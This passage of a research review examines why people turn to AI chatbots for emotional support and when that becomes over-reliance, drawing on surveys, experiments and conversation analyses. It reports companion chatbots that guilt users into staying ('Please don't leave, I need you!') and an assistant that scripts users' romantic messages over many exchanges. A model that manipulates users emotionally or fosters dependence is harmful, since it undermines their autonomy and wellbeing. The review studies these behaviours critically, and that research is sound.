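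Users also rated how much they believed Ash could help with their mental health, from 1 to 5. Those who mentioned shame or stigma gave ratings 0.45 points higher than those who didn't (p < .001), after adjusting for age, gender, comfort discussing mental health, and whether they mentioned cost or access problems. This difference is moderate, but shame accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ratings. Users who mentioned access problems gave ratings 0.31 points higher, and cost made no reliable difference.

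The app's records don't show that people who are ashamed to see a therapist use Ash more, though they might be expected to if asking Ash is easier than asking people. Users who mentioned shame had about 20% fewer sessions than similar users who didn't (an incidence rate ratio of 0.80, where 1 would mean equal numbers of sessions). The difference could be due to chance, because a gap at least this large would turn up in about 9 of every 100 such studies even if shame had nothing to do with use (p = .094). The data are compatible with anything from 39% fewer sessions to 4% more, so a large increase is unlikely.

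Practical obstacles did predict heavier use. People who mentioned trouble getting access to a therapist had 64% more sessions than those who didn't, and people who mentioned trouble paying had 70% more (IRRs of 1.64 and 1.70). Ash was free during the study. A few very heavy users could distort these figures, since half the sample had 12 sessions or fewer and one person had 1,680. But the share of people with more than 30 sessions follows the same pattern. It was 41% among people who mentioned access problems and 30% among those who didn't. For shame, the shares were 27% and 33%.

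Shame may affect what people value in a conversation without affecting how often they need one. A user might be very grateful for a single private talk about something they have never told anyone, while someone on a waiting list needs support every week until their appointment. People may also feel some of the same shame when talking to a chatbot.

Stamatis and colleagues matched people to their usage records by email address and found records for 307 of the 395. Their averages imply that they counted the other 88 as having had no sessions. Some of the 88 may have used Ash under a different address. People who are ashamed of needing help might be especially likely to do that, so the study could undercount their use.

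Some of the link between shame and helpfulness may come from how the researchers classified comments. Their example of fear of judgement is a user who wrote that Ash allowed them to be honest "without worrying about being misunderstood". This user is praising Ash as well as objecting to therapists, and anyone who wrote such a comment would presumably rate Ash highly.

### Do people who have tried therapy value Ash more?

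People who mentioned shame rated Ash higher than others did only if they had already seen a mental health professional. In that group, their average rating was 4.46, compared with 3.82 for those who didn't mention shame. Among people who had never seen a professional, the average was 3.96 whether or not they mentioned shame. Stamatis and colleagues suggest that shame can persist after people start therapy, and that Ash appeals to those who still find it hard to open up to a therapist.

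But the two groups answered different questions. People who had never seen a professional were asked why not. Nearly all would have named an obstacle, so those who didn't mention shame probably mentioned something else, such as cost. People who had seen a professional were invited to share any other thoughts about the experience. Those who didn't mention shame may therefore have included satisfied patients, who had less reason to be impressed by a chatbot. This alone could produce the reported difference between the groups. The numbers are also small, with shame mentioned by 46 people who had seen a professional and 25 who had not.

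The survey also asked people with experience of therapy to compare it with Ash. Of the 258 who did, 67% found Ash more helpful, and those who mentioned shame rated Ash 0.75 points higher on the five-point scale than the others did. People who found therapy humiliating would probably prefer almost any alternative, so the higher rating is better evidence about their therapy than about why they chose Ash.

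Two of the four authors work for Slingshot AI, and a third received research funding from it. The sample probably also favours the product, since people who disliked Ash may have stopped using it and ignored the email.

A more basic limit for testing prediction 1 is that everyone in the sample had already chosen Ash, which could hide an effect of shame. Suppose some people sign up because therapy embarrasses them and others because they are in serious distress. The embarrassed users would then have milder problems on average and need fewer sessions, even though shame led them to sign up.

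### Stigma about therapists and the intention to use AI

*Why Some Seek AI, Others Seek Therapists* (Park, Brown and Chu, 2025) surveyed 1,155 students at a university in the southeastern United States and 651 American adults. About 7% of the students and 10% of the adults never used generative AI. Participants rated possible benefits and drawbacks of AI and of human therapists from 0 to 100, and used the same scale to rate how strongly they intended to use each regularly for mental health support.

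The stigma questions covered whether people would feel embarrassed or ashamed to seek support. Adults' scores averaged 49 for therapists and 29 for AI, while students' averaged 47 and 38. Both differences were very unlikely to be due to chance. They support the cost hypothesis's assumption that people feel less ashamed of turning to a machine.

If the hypothesis is right, the people most embarrassed about seeing a therapist should also be the most inclined to use AI. To find which beliefs predicted people's intentions, Park and colleagues used LASSO, a form of regression that drops predictors that add little. They ran it on many random subsamples and kept the beliefs it selected in at least 80% of them.

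Embarrassment about seeing a therapist did not reliably predict the intention to use AI among adults or students. An earlier version of the paper, which also reports weaker links, gives a standardised coefficient of 0.02 for adults and none for students. At that size, an adult who was 30 points more embarrassed about seeing a therapist would score about 0.6 points higher out of 100 on the intention to use AI. The only reliable link involving stigma was between embarrassment about using AI and the intention to see a therapist. Students who were one standard deviation (about 29 points) more embarrassed about using AI scored 1.64 points higher on the intention to see a therapist.

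The emotional support people expected from AI was a much stronger predictor of their intention to use it. An increase of one standard deviation in expected support was associated with an increase in intention of 5.00 points among students and 11.16 points among adults, for whom it was the strongest predictor. Both groups expected more emotional support from therapists than from AI and were more inclined to use a therapist. Adults rated their intention to use a therapist at 59 and their intention to use AI at 37, while students' ratings were 56 for a therapist and 26 for AI.

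Students who doubted that therapists were reliable or helpful were also more interested in AI (b = 3.08). This fits the rival explanation that people choose the source they expect to be better.

Park and colleagues' participants rated AI at about 83 for accessibility and therapists at about 50, but seeing AI as more accessible did not reliably predict an intention to use it. Ash users, however, had more sessions if they had trouble reaching a therapist. These findings are compatible because Park and colleagues asked about AI's advantages in general, while the Ash users described obstacles they had faced themselves.

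This result does not necessarily refute prediction 1. LASSO estimates the effect of each belief with the others held constant. Feeling ashamed in front of therapists may lead someone to expect little emotional support from them, and students who expected less support from therapists were more inclined to use AI (b = −1.88). Some of the effect of shame could therefore appear in the coefficient for expected support. Participants also rated whether they intended to use AI "regularly", which would exclude someone who wanted to confess one embarrassing thing and never return. People's intentions also may not match what they do in distress.

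The survey also compares AI with a therapist, although most people with a problem would first consider telling someone they know. Adults who preferred help from family or friends over a therapist were slightly more inclined to use AI (b = 2.15). If people used AI mainly because they dreaded asking friends, one might expect these adults to be less inclined to use it. Perhaps they see talking to friends or chatbots as informal, and therapy as something for serious illness.

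### Not wanting to burden another person

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, asked more directly why people had turned to AI instead of another person. They first read Reddit posts about AI and mental distress to draw up a list of possible reasons. They then surveyed 202 American adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had recent mental health concerns, such as suicidal thoughts or symptoms of a diagnosed condition. Participants could choose as many reasons as they liked.

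| Reason for using AI for emotional support | Share of participants | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% | Fear of burdening |
| Expected judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% | Self-esteem threat, or doubts about the quality of support |
| Had no trusted person to talk to | 40.1% | Loneliness |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% | Structural barrier |
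| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% | Structural barrier |
| Did not think the concern serious enough for professional help | 27.7% | Could be modesty, shame or a mild problem |
| Feared what might happen after telling a professional | 21.3% | Often autonomy threat |

Fear of burdening others was also the reason people most often named as the most important, although only 17.8% did so. Loneliness doesn't fully explain these answers. Since 62.4% mentioned burden and 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted, at least 22% of participants feared burdening someone but didn't say they lacked a person they trusted.

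Lack of professional care doesn't fully explain them either. At the time of the survey, 71.3% of participants were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both, and only 15.3% had received no professional care in the past year. Varadarajan and colleagues conclude that AI may fill gaps both in what people feel able to disclose and in access to care. But the selection criteria favoured people who had been in contact with professionals, because one way to qualify was to have symptoms of a diagnosed condition or be treated for one. Almost 95% had received a diagnosis at some point. People who have never managed to see a doctor might mention cost and waiting lists more often.

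Nearly half of participants (49.0%) named an interpersonal reason as the most important, compared with 18.8% who named a problem of access. This is weaker evidence for the cost hypothesis than it looks, because the interpersonal category includes having nobody to trust and having nobody available at the time, which are really loneliness and lack of access. The survey also offered four interpersonal reasons and only two about access to professional care, so interpersonal reasons had more chances to be chosen as most important.

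Some participants who feared the consequences of telling a professional had practical worries. One was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, and nobody else could look after him if the participant went into hospital. This participant's fear was about losing control over what happened next and had little to do with shame. Confiding in a chatbot seemed less likely to lead to a hospital admission.

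### Suicidal thoughts and reliance on AI

About half of the participants (51.5%) had thought about suicide or wished to be dead in the past year. They reported similar benefits from AI as other participants, but more problems. They also scored about half a standard deviation higher (d = 0.47) on a four-item measure of reliance. The items covered needing AI to cope, finding it hard to cut down, worrying that it had become too important, and using it even when it interfered with sleep, work or relationships. These items describe something close to over-reliance, but high scores were uncommon, with only 21.8% of the whole sample reaching the midpoint of the scale.

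These results do not establish that people who feel like a burden become suicidal, turn to AI and then can't stop. A prominent theory of suicide gives a central role to perceived burdensomeness, the belief that others would be better off without you. Not wanting to worry a friend on a bad evening is much milder, and Varadarajan and colleagues point out that their question did not measure a general sense of being a liability. They also say they cannot infer that fear of burdening others explains the link between suicidal thoughts and reliance. They surveyed people only once, so suicidal thoughts could have led to reliance, reliance could have made people feel worse, or severe distress could have caused both.

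One participant's experience suggests that fear of burdening others might contribute to reliance on AI. This 21-year-old had tried to stop using AI but kept going back, and thought they had "pushed people away" with the excuse of not wanting to burden them. Another participant used AI to get through panic attacks because they didn't want to burden others, but was also in therapy and said that AI had not replaced human support.

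### What people's own reasons can and cannot establish

The survey included only AI users, so it can show which reasons are common among them but not whether those reasons set them apart from non-users. If 62% of people who never use AI also hesitate to burden their friends, that hesitation wouldn't predict who turns to a chatbot. The survey also doesn't report whether users who feared burdening others used AI more often than users who didn't.

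People can also give reasons that are more flattering than accurate. Saying you wanted to spare your friends sounds more considerate than saying you have no friends or were afraid of looking pathetic. People may also misremember why they first opened a chatbot months ago, particularly if they are prompted with a list of reasons.

Some people start using AI for emotional support without clearly choosing to. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, eight of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started by using the chatbot for tasks such as schoolwork or planning, and gradually began to tell it about their lives. One participant couldn't remember how it began and noticed only after a conversation had become upsetting. In the worked example, the woman at midnight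 weighs up her friend against the AI. But someone who already asks a chatbot to draft emails may not feel that telling it about a bad day is asking for help.

Help-seeking costs could still influence whether people keep turning to AI. Vecchione and colleagues found that some people avoided telling friends about their troubles because they didn't want to be the friend who always has problems. One participant felt judged by real people, even while believing they weren't judging, but felt no shame with a chatbot. Others mentioned the price of therapy, waiting lists, or moving somewhere they knew nobody. Many had more than one of these reasons, so sorting users into those who are ashamed and those who lack access makes little sense.

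In surveys of new users, people state their motives before the product can influence their answers. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2025) surveyed 527 people who had responded to online advertisements for a study of Clare, an AI that offers mental health support by phone. Only seven had used it before. From a list of possible motives, 36% chose avoiding embarrassment and 35% chose concern about their appearance in face-to-face consultations.

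These motives are common, but for each one, almost two thirds of participants did not choose it. Worrying about how you look is also different from worrying about needing help. Someone might be happy to admit to anxiety over the phone and still hate sitting opposite a stranger. In the sample, 86% reported high levels of loneliness, so many participants may have had few people to ask. The company that developed Clare is also one of the study's listed affiliations.

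*Beyond Judgment* (Sharmin and Ratna, 2026) gives a better idea of what happens when help is close by but comes with criticism. It surveyed 107 mothers and pregnant women about using chatbots for reassurance, with a particular focus on South Asian family expectations. More than half valued human warmth more than AI, but a sizeable minority used AI to avoid judgement. This was more common among women in joint families, where several generations share a home.

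A mother in a joint family may live with a mother-in-law who has raised four children and would know what to do. If the mother asks a chatbot instead, lack of access is probably not the reason, at least during the day. But the mother-in-law may also say that she managed without help. Being a good mother is central to how many women see themselves, so questions about childcare can be ego-central problems, and the theory predicts that asking for help with them will be hard.

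The result is suggestive at best. Only 31 of the women lived in joint families, and they found the survey through Facebook groups and friends. The survey opened by saying that it examined how women use AI to avoid judgement, which may have attracted women who did so or encouraged respondents to say that they did. Still, the result is a useful counterexample to the idea that people turn to AI mainly because they are alone.

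### Is fear of burdening a cost to the person who asks?

Fear of burdening others is the most common reason in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, but it is unclear whether this fits Nadler's theory, which is about what people themselves lose by asking. If the woman decides not to message her friend because she fears being a burden, she may be protecting herself, her friend or both.

A person might be afraid that her friend will think she is needy, which would threaten her self-esteem. The people who told Vecchione and colleagues that they didn't want to be the friend who always has problems seem to have been worried about their reputation. One of them said that you are never a burden to people who love you, but that "you still don't want to be a burden". If this person had worried only about inconveniencing loved ones, believing that they didn't mind should have ended the worry. The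 person may still have been reluctant to ask because they didn't want to see themselves as dependent.

She might also feel that she would owe her friend something. A participant in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues expected to have to offer "usefulness as payment" for emotional support. This is a harsh form of indebtedness, because the participant doubted that anyone would offer support without getting something in return. Paying a therapist should prevent this debt, but it can create its own discomfort. One Ash user was terrified of opening up to "someone real who talks to me for profit".

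Or the woman might just want her friend to get some sleep. The survey asked about not wanting to "burden or worry" someone, and the friend is the one who would worry. Similarly, a person who hides a frightening diagnosis from an elderly parent may not be afraid of looking weak or concerned about repaying anything. Strictly speaking, concern for the other person isn't a help-seeking cost, because the person who stays silent doesn't expect to lose anything by asking.

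People may also turn to AI because they want to enjoy their time with friends. A participant in the interviews by Vecchione and colleagues said of seeing friends and family, "I don't want to use that time to vent". Someone who has only an hour a week with a close friend may prefer to spend it laughing, and asking for support would take time away from that.

Researchers could separate these motives by changing the situation. If the friend had called last week with problems of her own, the woman would have less reason to feel indebted, but the friend would be just as tired. If the friend was on holiday with nothing to do, the woman wouldn't be keeping her up, but could still look needy. An anonymous helpline volunteer would have no lasting opinion of the woman, but would still have to listen to her troubles. The surveys and interviews did not compare situations like these.

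The answer affects how much the survey supports the theory. All of these motives make a chatbot attractive, because it doesn't get tired, keep track of favors or have better things to talk about. But someone with no fear of looking inadequate could be just as concerned about a friend's sleep. A finding that considerate people use AI would support the broad idea that asking other people is harder than asking a machine, but not Nadler's more specific claim that people avoid help to protect their self-esteem.

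### How close the measures come to self-esteem threat

None of these surveys measured self-esteem threat directly. Stamatis and colleagues counted mentions of shame in comments about therapy, including fear of what others would think. Park and colleagues asked about embarrassment, but not whether needing help would make people think less of themselves. The answer about judgement in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey also covers misunderstanding, and someone can expect a friend to misunderstand without feeling inadequate.

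Self-stigma comes closer, because it concerns how people see themselves. Stamatis and colleagues cite a study of young adults in which those with more self-stigma about human therapy had more positive attitudes to AI therapy. This is consistent with prediction 1, but a positive attitude doesn't mean someone uses AI, and self-stigma about therapy may have little to do with telling a friend about a quarrel.

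Shi and colleagues' experiments remain better evidence than any of these surveys about how people choose where to seek support, because they measured how judgmental participants expected the AI and the stranger to be and then had them choose between the two. Researchers could adapt this method to friends by asking people to think of a current problem and a particular friend. Participants would rate how inadequate they would feel asking that friend for help and, separately, how much they would mind keeping the friend up. A week later, researchers could ask whom they had told about the problem.

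## Does help from AI feel like a loss of autonomy?

The woman at midnight decides when to open the chatbot and what to ask it. Some AI tools offer help without being asked. Gmail, for example, can finish people's sentences as they type. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) drew on Nadler's work to test how people react to AI help they didn't request.

### Unrequested help from ChatGPT and from a colleague

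In the first of two experiments, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client. They either asked for help with ideas or were offered it without asking. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor, and both used almost the same words.

Participants then rated five statements from 1 to 7. The statements were that the helper made them question their competence, challenged their ability, challenged their status, and made them anxious, and that they would probably lose status by using the helper's ideas. Higher averages mean participants felt more threatened.

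| Helper | Requested help | Unrequested help |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

Participants found unrequested help more threatening than requested help from both ChatGPT and the colleague, but the increase was three times as large for the colleague. They found ChatGPT's help more threatening than the colleague's when they had asked for it, and about equally threatening when they hadn't.

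This last result doesn't fit well with the cost hypothesis, which assumes that asking a machine for help is easier than asking a person. Harari and Amir suggest that people can accept a colleague's help comfortably because they expect to return the favour, which they can't do for ChatGPT. If so, people find a chatbot easy to ask because they owe it nothing, but they also can't restore equality by repaying it. The experiment didn't measure whether participants thought about returning favours, though. They may instead have worried about their reputation, since using a colleague's ideas is ordinary teamwork but using ChatGPT's might look like cheating. That worry would matter less in a private conversation about a quarrel.

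In the second experiment, 571 workers imagined using an AI add-on for PowerPoint. Some imagined asking it for help, some imagined it offering help that they could accept or decline, and some imagined finding that it had already drafted the presentation. The average threat was 2.47 for requested help, 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the unrequested draft. The last two did not reliably differ.

Participants seem to have minded the suggestion that they needed help more than any loss of control. If they had mainly minded losing control, the draft should have bothered them more than the offer, because the AI had acted without permission. This is consistent with Baker's finding that people expected the same autonomy whether they asked a colleague for help or the colleague offered it. But none of the five statements mentioned freedom or control, so the experiments could not have detected a separate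 threat to autonomy.

Participants who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help, with a correlation of −0.47 in both experiments. As in Baker's experiment, they gave both ratings in one sitting, so this is weak evidence that the threat made them less willing. The threat was also mild, as every average threat rating was below the midpoint of the scale.

Harari and Amir also cite Diebel and colleagues, who found that unrequested AI support can lower people's confidence in their own competence, particularly when the AI seems very knowledgeable. This suggests that people sometimes react to a machine's vast resources the way Fisher and Nadler's participants did to the rich partner.

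All this evidence is about work. Harari and Amir point out that a presentation is a visible test of competence, and that more private or routine tasks may be less threatening. They also measured what people said they would do in an imagined situation. If a companion app asked the woman whether she was all right, she might be touched or wonder how it knew, but she would have little reason to doubt her abilities.

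People's reactions to a working tool were more varied. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) describes a writing tool that made suggestions without being asked. One participant liked its suggestions about phrasing but felt that "my territory was invaded" when it proposed themes. The researchers suggest that people may feel freer to reject ideas they made no effort to request. They have not yet tested this, but if it is true, such help would differ from help between friends, where turning down an unrequested favour can cause offence.

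### Self-determination theory and emotional support

Self-determination theory holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness, which means feeling connected to others. Huang and colleagues used the theory to interpret 5,370 Reddit posts and their comments. They treated companionship and intimacy with AI as relatedness, coping with distress as competence, and religious, moral and existential questions as autonomy. For example, the autonomy category included a Buddhist who had no suitable teacher nearby and used AI to understand a scripture.

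Autonomy in this study has little to do with whether help feels controlling. Five of the 11 Reddit communities were about religion or spirituality, which probably influenced the choice of category. The posts about competence are more relevant, because autonomy threat includes the fear of becoming less able to cope alone.

Some of these users were content to depend on AI. One, who was already seeing a therapist and a psychiatrist or psychologist, relied heavily on it for help with anxiety, alcoholism and an abusive situation, and hoped the AI would never change. Another was so absorbed in chatting that their work suffered, so they began telling the AI when it was time to work and used a favourite character as a partner to hold them to their goals. This second use is closer to autonomy-oriented help, although it isn't clear whether the user could have kept to those goals without the character.

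Huang and colleagues argue that the competence people gain from AI may be provisional or misleading. They also doubt that reflection with a chatbot is as independent as it feels, because the system's training and its tendency to reinforce beliefs influence the user's conclusions. For example, someone might feel that they had reached their own conclusion about a friend when the AI had only agreed with their first complaint. The posts can't show how often this happens, since they contain only what users chose to report.

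### Young adults who feel their abilities fading

The young adults who told Milton and colleagues that they were dependent on AI were often less content with their dependence than those Reddit users were. Some relied on AI for decisions and emotions as well as tasks. One felt they had to talk to a chatbot to feel better when they had a strong emotion such as anxiety. Another felt "almost" helpless when facing a new problem without AI, even though they knew they could learn to solve it. Others wondered whether they had ever been as skilled as they thought.

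Participants also described people they knew who depended on AI. Some reportedly couldn't reply to someone without first asking a chatbot what to say, and one reportedly couldn't process emotions without it.

Milton and colleagues interpret these accounts through self-determination theory. Handing over decisions reduces autonomy, fading skills reduce competence, and consulting chatbots instead of people weakens relatedness. The discomfort seems to come later than it did in the early experiments on help. Fisher and Nadler's participants felt worse soon after receiving aid from a rich partner, whereas these young adults noticed a problem after using AI repeatedly. Someone deciding whether to open a chatbot may not take that later discomfort into account.

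This is still weak evidence about companion AI. Only five of the 74 people who described themselves as dependent used chatbots for companionship, and many of the examples concerned schoolwork, programming or planning. The researchers also didn't test anyone's abilities. A programmer who now reviews code instead of writing it may well be out of practice, but a student who compares their essays with ChatGPT's could wrongly feel that their writing has got worse.

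### Reliance and ready-made messages in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for reliance in what people actually typed. They used AI models to screen and rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Their category of "reliance and dependency" covers users who have come to need AI to function well in daily life, and it has four levels:

| Level | How the user relies on AI |
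|---|---|
| None | Treats it as one resource among many and functions normally without it |
| Mild | Checks it habitually or feels uncomfortable without it, but still functions |
| Moderate | Has difficulty functioning without it and is distressed when it is unavailable |
| Severe | Cannot function without it |

The analysis covered 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about one in 390 of the total. In the most serious cases, people consulted Claude before almost every action, for example asking whether to shower or eat first. Most users had some human support, though with gaps. In about a quarter of cases, other support was absent, estranged or rejected.

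The figure of one in 390 is a share of conversations, so it doesn't measure how many people were reliant. It also covers every use of Claude, and about 40% of conversations were about software development. Reliance could be much more common among people seeking emotional support. The ratings are approximate too. More than 95% were within one level of a human rater's judgement, but an error of one level could label mild reliance as moderate.

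Conversations in which people handed Claude decisions or actions that involved their values come closer to dependency-oriented help. Sharma and colleagues analysed 13,172 moderate or severe cases (about 0.9% of the total). Most often, Claude wrote a complete script for the user, and the most common subject was personal relationships. One group of users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis and told them when to send each message. The users accepted these with few changes and immediately returned for the next message.

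For the woman, this would be like having her friend write the apology and then every later message to her sister. The friend would presumably get tired of it, and the woman might be embarrassed to keep asking.

Users seem to like this sort of help, at least at first. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". The researchers do not report approval ratings for reliance itself.

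High ratings suggest that most of these users did not find a full solution threatening. But people who dislike being told what to say may never have asked for a script, and a rating of a whole conversation can't show whether the same person would have preferred help writing their own message.

A person can lose a skill without losing autonomy. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Relying on AI to word a formal letter may be equally harmless. It is more serious if a man can't talk to his partner without a script from AI, because he will often need to talk to her without one.

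### Feeling in control without being able to cope alone

A chatbot can supply a full solution every time and still leave the user feeling free, because the user starts the conversation and can ignore any answer or ask for a different one. Nobody insists on helping or expects thanks. Chatbot users may therefore have to notice their growing dependence without the pressure and obligation that can alert people who rely on a human helper.

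Experiments by Shi and colleagues offer some evidence about whether choosing AI makes its help feel better. The researchers randomly assigned some people to talk to an AI. Those who had chosen the AI beforehand found it more empathetic and enjoyed the conversation more than those who had wanted a human, although another AI judged its replies to be equally empathetic in both groups.

Having a free choice is probably not the main reason, because getting the partner they had chosen made no reliable difference for people who talked to a stranger. Those who chose AI may simply have liked it more from the start.

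Users may also have less control over when a conversation ends than they seem to. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) includes an experiment in which people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion modelled on popular apps and then said goodbye. In one version it answered, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Other versions used tactics such as the fear of missing out or pressure to reply. A person can close the app at any time, but someone who stays out of guilt is not choosing very freely. Reactance theory would predict that some users leave because the app is trying to keep them.

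Felt control and the ability to cope alone need different measures. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), a study of couples, includes a questionnaire on whether people could express themselves freely with a chatbot and whether it pressured them to respond in certain ways. A man who quarrels with his partner about money could report complete freedom and still be unable to raise the subject without a script. To measure his ability to cope alone, researchers would have to see how he manages a conversation with her without the AI.

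Asking people whether they could cope alone is not a good way to find out. The junior software developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) felt more capable with AI but felt less ownership of the results. They tended to recognise dependence on AI in other people and deny it in themselves, so they may have underestimated their own dependence or overestimated their colleagues'. Milton and colleagues' participants could have made the opposite mistake by underestimating what they could still do on their own.

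### Do people ask companion AI for tools, solutions or comfort?

According to prediction 6, people who value their autonomy will ask AI for tools, while others will ask for solutions or soothing. To test this, researchers would need to measure how much people value autonomy and record what they ask for. Nobody appears to have done both with companion AI.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 people in the United States about using AI in a mental health crisis and classified their requests. It is the closest record of what people ask for, but such requests are hard to sort into tools, solutions and comfort. One respondent wanted motivation from Character.AI to get out of bed, which could mean a method for getting started or just encouragement. Advice can be a tool, such as a way to calm down, or a solution, such as being told to leave a partner.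 Someone who vents may want comfort or may be trying to sort out their thoughts. People in a crisis may also want comfort even if they are normally independent.

What people type affects the help they receive. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) found that AI responses to people who were venting were more soothing than responses to people seeking advice, by 0.58 standard deviations, and endorsed the person's view of the situation more, by 0.31. Still, at least 80% of responses contained some soothing, so people who ask only for advice will often get comfort too.

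The AI also helped people see the problem differently more often, and endorsed their view less, when it played a therapist than when it played a friend. A person who wants tools may therefore get less useful help from an app that presents itself as a friend. This makes the kind of help people receive a poor guide to the kind they wanted.

Harari and Amir also cite evidence of differing preferences outside emotional support. In research by Ma and colleagues, humanitarian negotiators strongly resisted AI that told them what to do but welcomed help with analysis. This fits the prediction if they valued their independence as negotiators, though they may simply have thought the AI's recommendations were risky.

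The players in *Oops, Not Now* (2026), a study of AI help in a video game, also wanted different kinds of help. One preferred a complete solution. Another wanted only a hint, but explained that they were close to solving the problem and might otherwise have needed a full explanation. The same person may therefore ask for tools one day and a solution the next, as employees do when they face different kinds of pressure at work.

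*Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) uses a coding scheme that distinguishes students who ask an AI tutor for hints or explanations from those who want the finished answer. Researchers could apply a similar scheme to conversations with companion AI and give the users Komissarouk and colleagues' questionnaire about the help they usually prefer.

The scheme would have to treat comfort differently, however. It counts asking for the full answer without trying first as a misuse of help, which makes sense for homework. The prediction is plausible for problems such as quarrels about money, where a person can learn to manage the next one better. It is much less useful for grief, because someone who values their independence may still want comfort when there is nothing to solve.

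## Does a low cost of asking lead to over-reliance?

A chatbot that is easy to ask can lead to over-reliance, but it doesn't always. The woman who typed out her quarrel at midnight could come to rely on it too much if she opens the app after every small upset and gradually stops calling a friend whose help she needs. She could also end up having three useful conversations with it a year. Ash users who mentioned shame about therapy had no more sessions than other users.

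Loneliness is the main alternative explanation for over-reliance, since someone with few friends has more time to fill and fewer people to turn to. Hardly any researchers have measured both loneliness and the cost of asking, which is necessary to compare the two explanations. Most measured self-esteem, loneliness or the number of people a user can confide in, so any role for the cost of asking has to be inferred.

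### Low self-esteem and problematic use

*Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 563 adults who had used AI chatbots. Participants rated eight statements about their self-esteem and five about problematic use, such as having tried and failed to cut down. People with lower self-esteem tended to report more problematic use (r = −0.45). Self-esteem therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation in problematic use, which is a lot for a single trait.

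The researchers also tested what might connect low self-esteem to problematic use. People with low self-esteem were more socially anxious, more inclined to use chatbots to forget their troubles (escapism), and more absorbed while chatting (flow). All three were associated with more problematic use. The indirect effects were −0.07 through social anxiety, −0.05 through escapism, −0.03 through flow, and −0.02 through escapism and then flow. Together they make up about two fifths of the total link, leaving a direct effect of −0.28.

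Social anxiety comes closest to a help-seeking cost, because socially anxious people worry that others will judge them or find them a nuisance. But it accounts for only about a sixth of the link. The questions were also about dealing with people in general, and someone who is anxious at parties may be comfortable confiding in an old friend.

All the answers came from one survey, so the order of events is unknown. Someone who has neglected friends and work for a chatbot might think less of themselves as a result. The survey also covered chatbot use for any purpose, so some participants may have struggled to stop using a chatbot for work.

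The result and prediction 3, that people with high self-esteem shift most towards AI, can both be true because the prediction is about source choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a confident man has four embarrassing problems in a year, and would tell a friend about one of them and a chatbot about all four. A man with low self-esteem has 30 such problems, and would tell a friend about 12 and a chatbot about 18. The confident man shifts more, since AI raises the share of problems he will talk about from 25% to 100%, compared with 40% to 60% for the other man. But the man with low self-esteem has 18 conversations with the chatbot, while the confident man has four, so he has more chances to become reliant on it.

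This makes prediction 3 possible but doesn't support it, because nobody has measured the shift. Yao and colleagues' results also fit the rival vulnerability explanation, that people with low self-esteem have the most to lose. Self-esteem and social anxiety correlated at −0.49, which suggests that people with low self-esteem generally find it harder to face other people. Prediction 3 looks doubtful as a general claim but more plausible for ego-central problems, the kind Nadler studied.

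### Dependent users who aren't lonely

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 people who had used companion chatbots weekly for at least a month. They used software to group people with similar answers into seven profiles. The scores for loneliness and problematic use are in standard deviations above or below the average user.

| Profile | Share of users | Loneliness | Problematic use |
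|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled Dependent | 18.3% | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lonely Moderate | 13.6% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Socially Challenged Frequent | 10.9% | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Lonely Light | 14.6% | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Well-Adjusted Moderate | 23.0% | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Disengaged Light | 7.7% | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| AI-Wary Light | 11.9% | −0.5 | −1.0 |

Fulfilled Dependent Users scored high on problematic use and had long sessions and strong feelings for their chatbots, but they also had adequate social lives and said the chatbot had improved their dealings with people. Lonely Moderate Users had nearly as much problematic use, but they had few social contacts and preferred chatbots to humans. Lonely Light Users stood out for low self-esteem, yet their problematic use was only average. People can therefore score high on problematic use without being lonely, and neither loneliness nor low self-esteem always comes with a high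 score.

It is debatable whether Fulfilled Dependent Users over-rely on AI. Liu and colleagues compare them to keen gamers who benefit from playing a lot. But loneliness is only one possible harm of heavy use, and someone with plenty of friends can still lose sleep or fall behind at work.

Heavy use also did not predict problematic use well. The correlation was 0.30 for session length and 0.34 for frequency of use, so each accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in problematic use between users.

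The seven profiles are useful descriptions, but they aren't distinct types of people. The silhouette score, a standard measure of how well groups separate, was −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. A typical user was therefore about as similar to people in a neighbouring group as to people in their own.

### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. Only about 12% named companionship as their main motive, but 51.0% described their favourite chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and over 80% of donated chat sessions involved seeking support.

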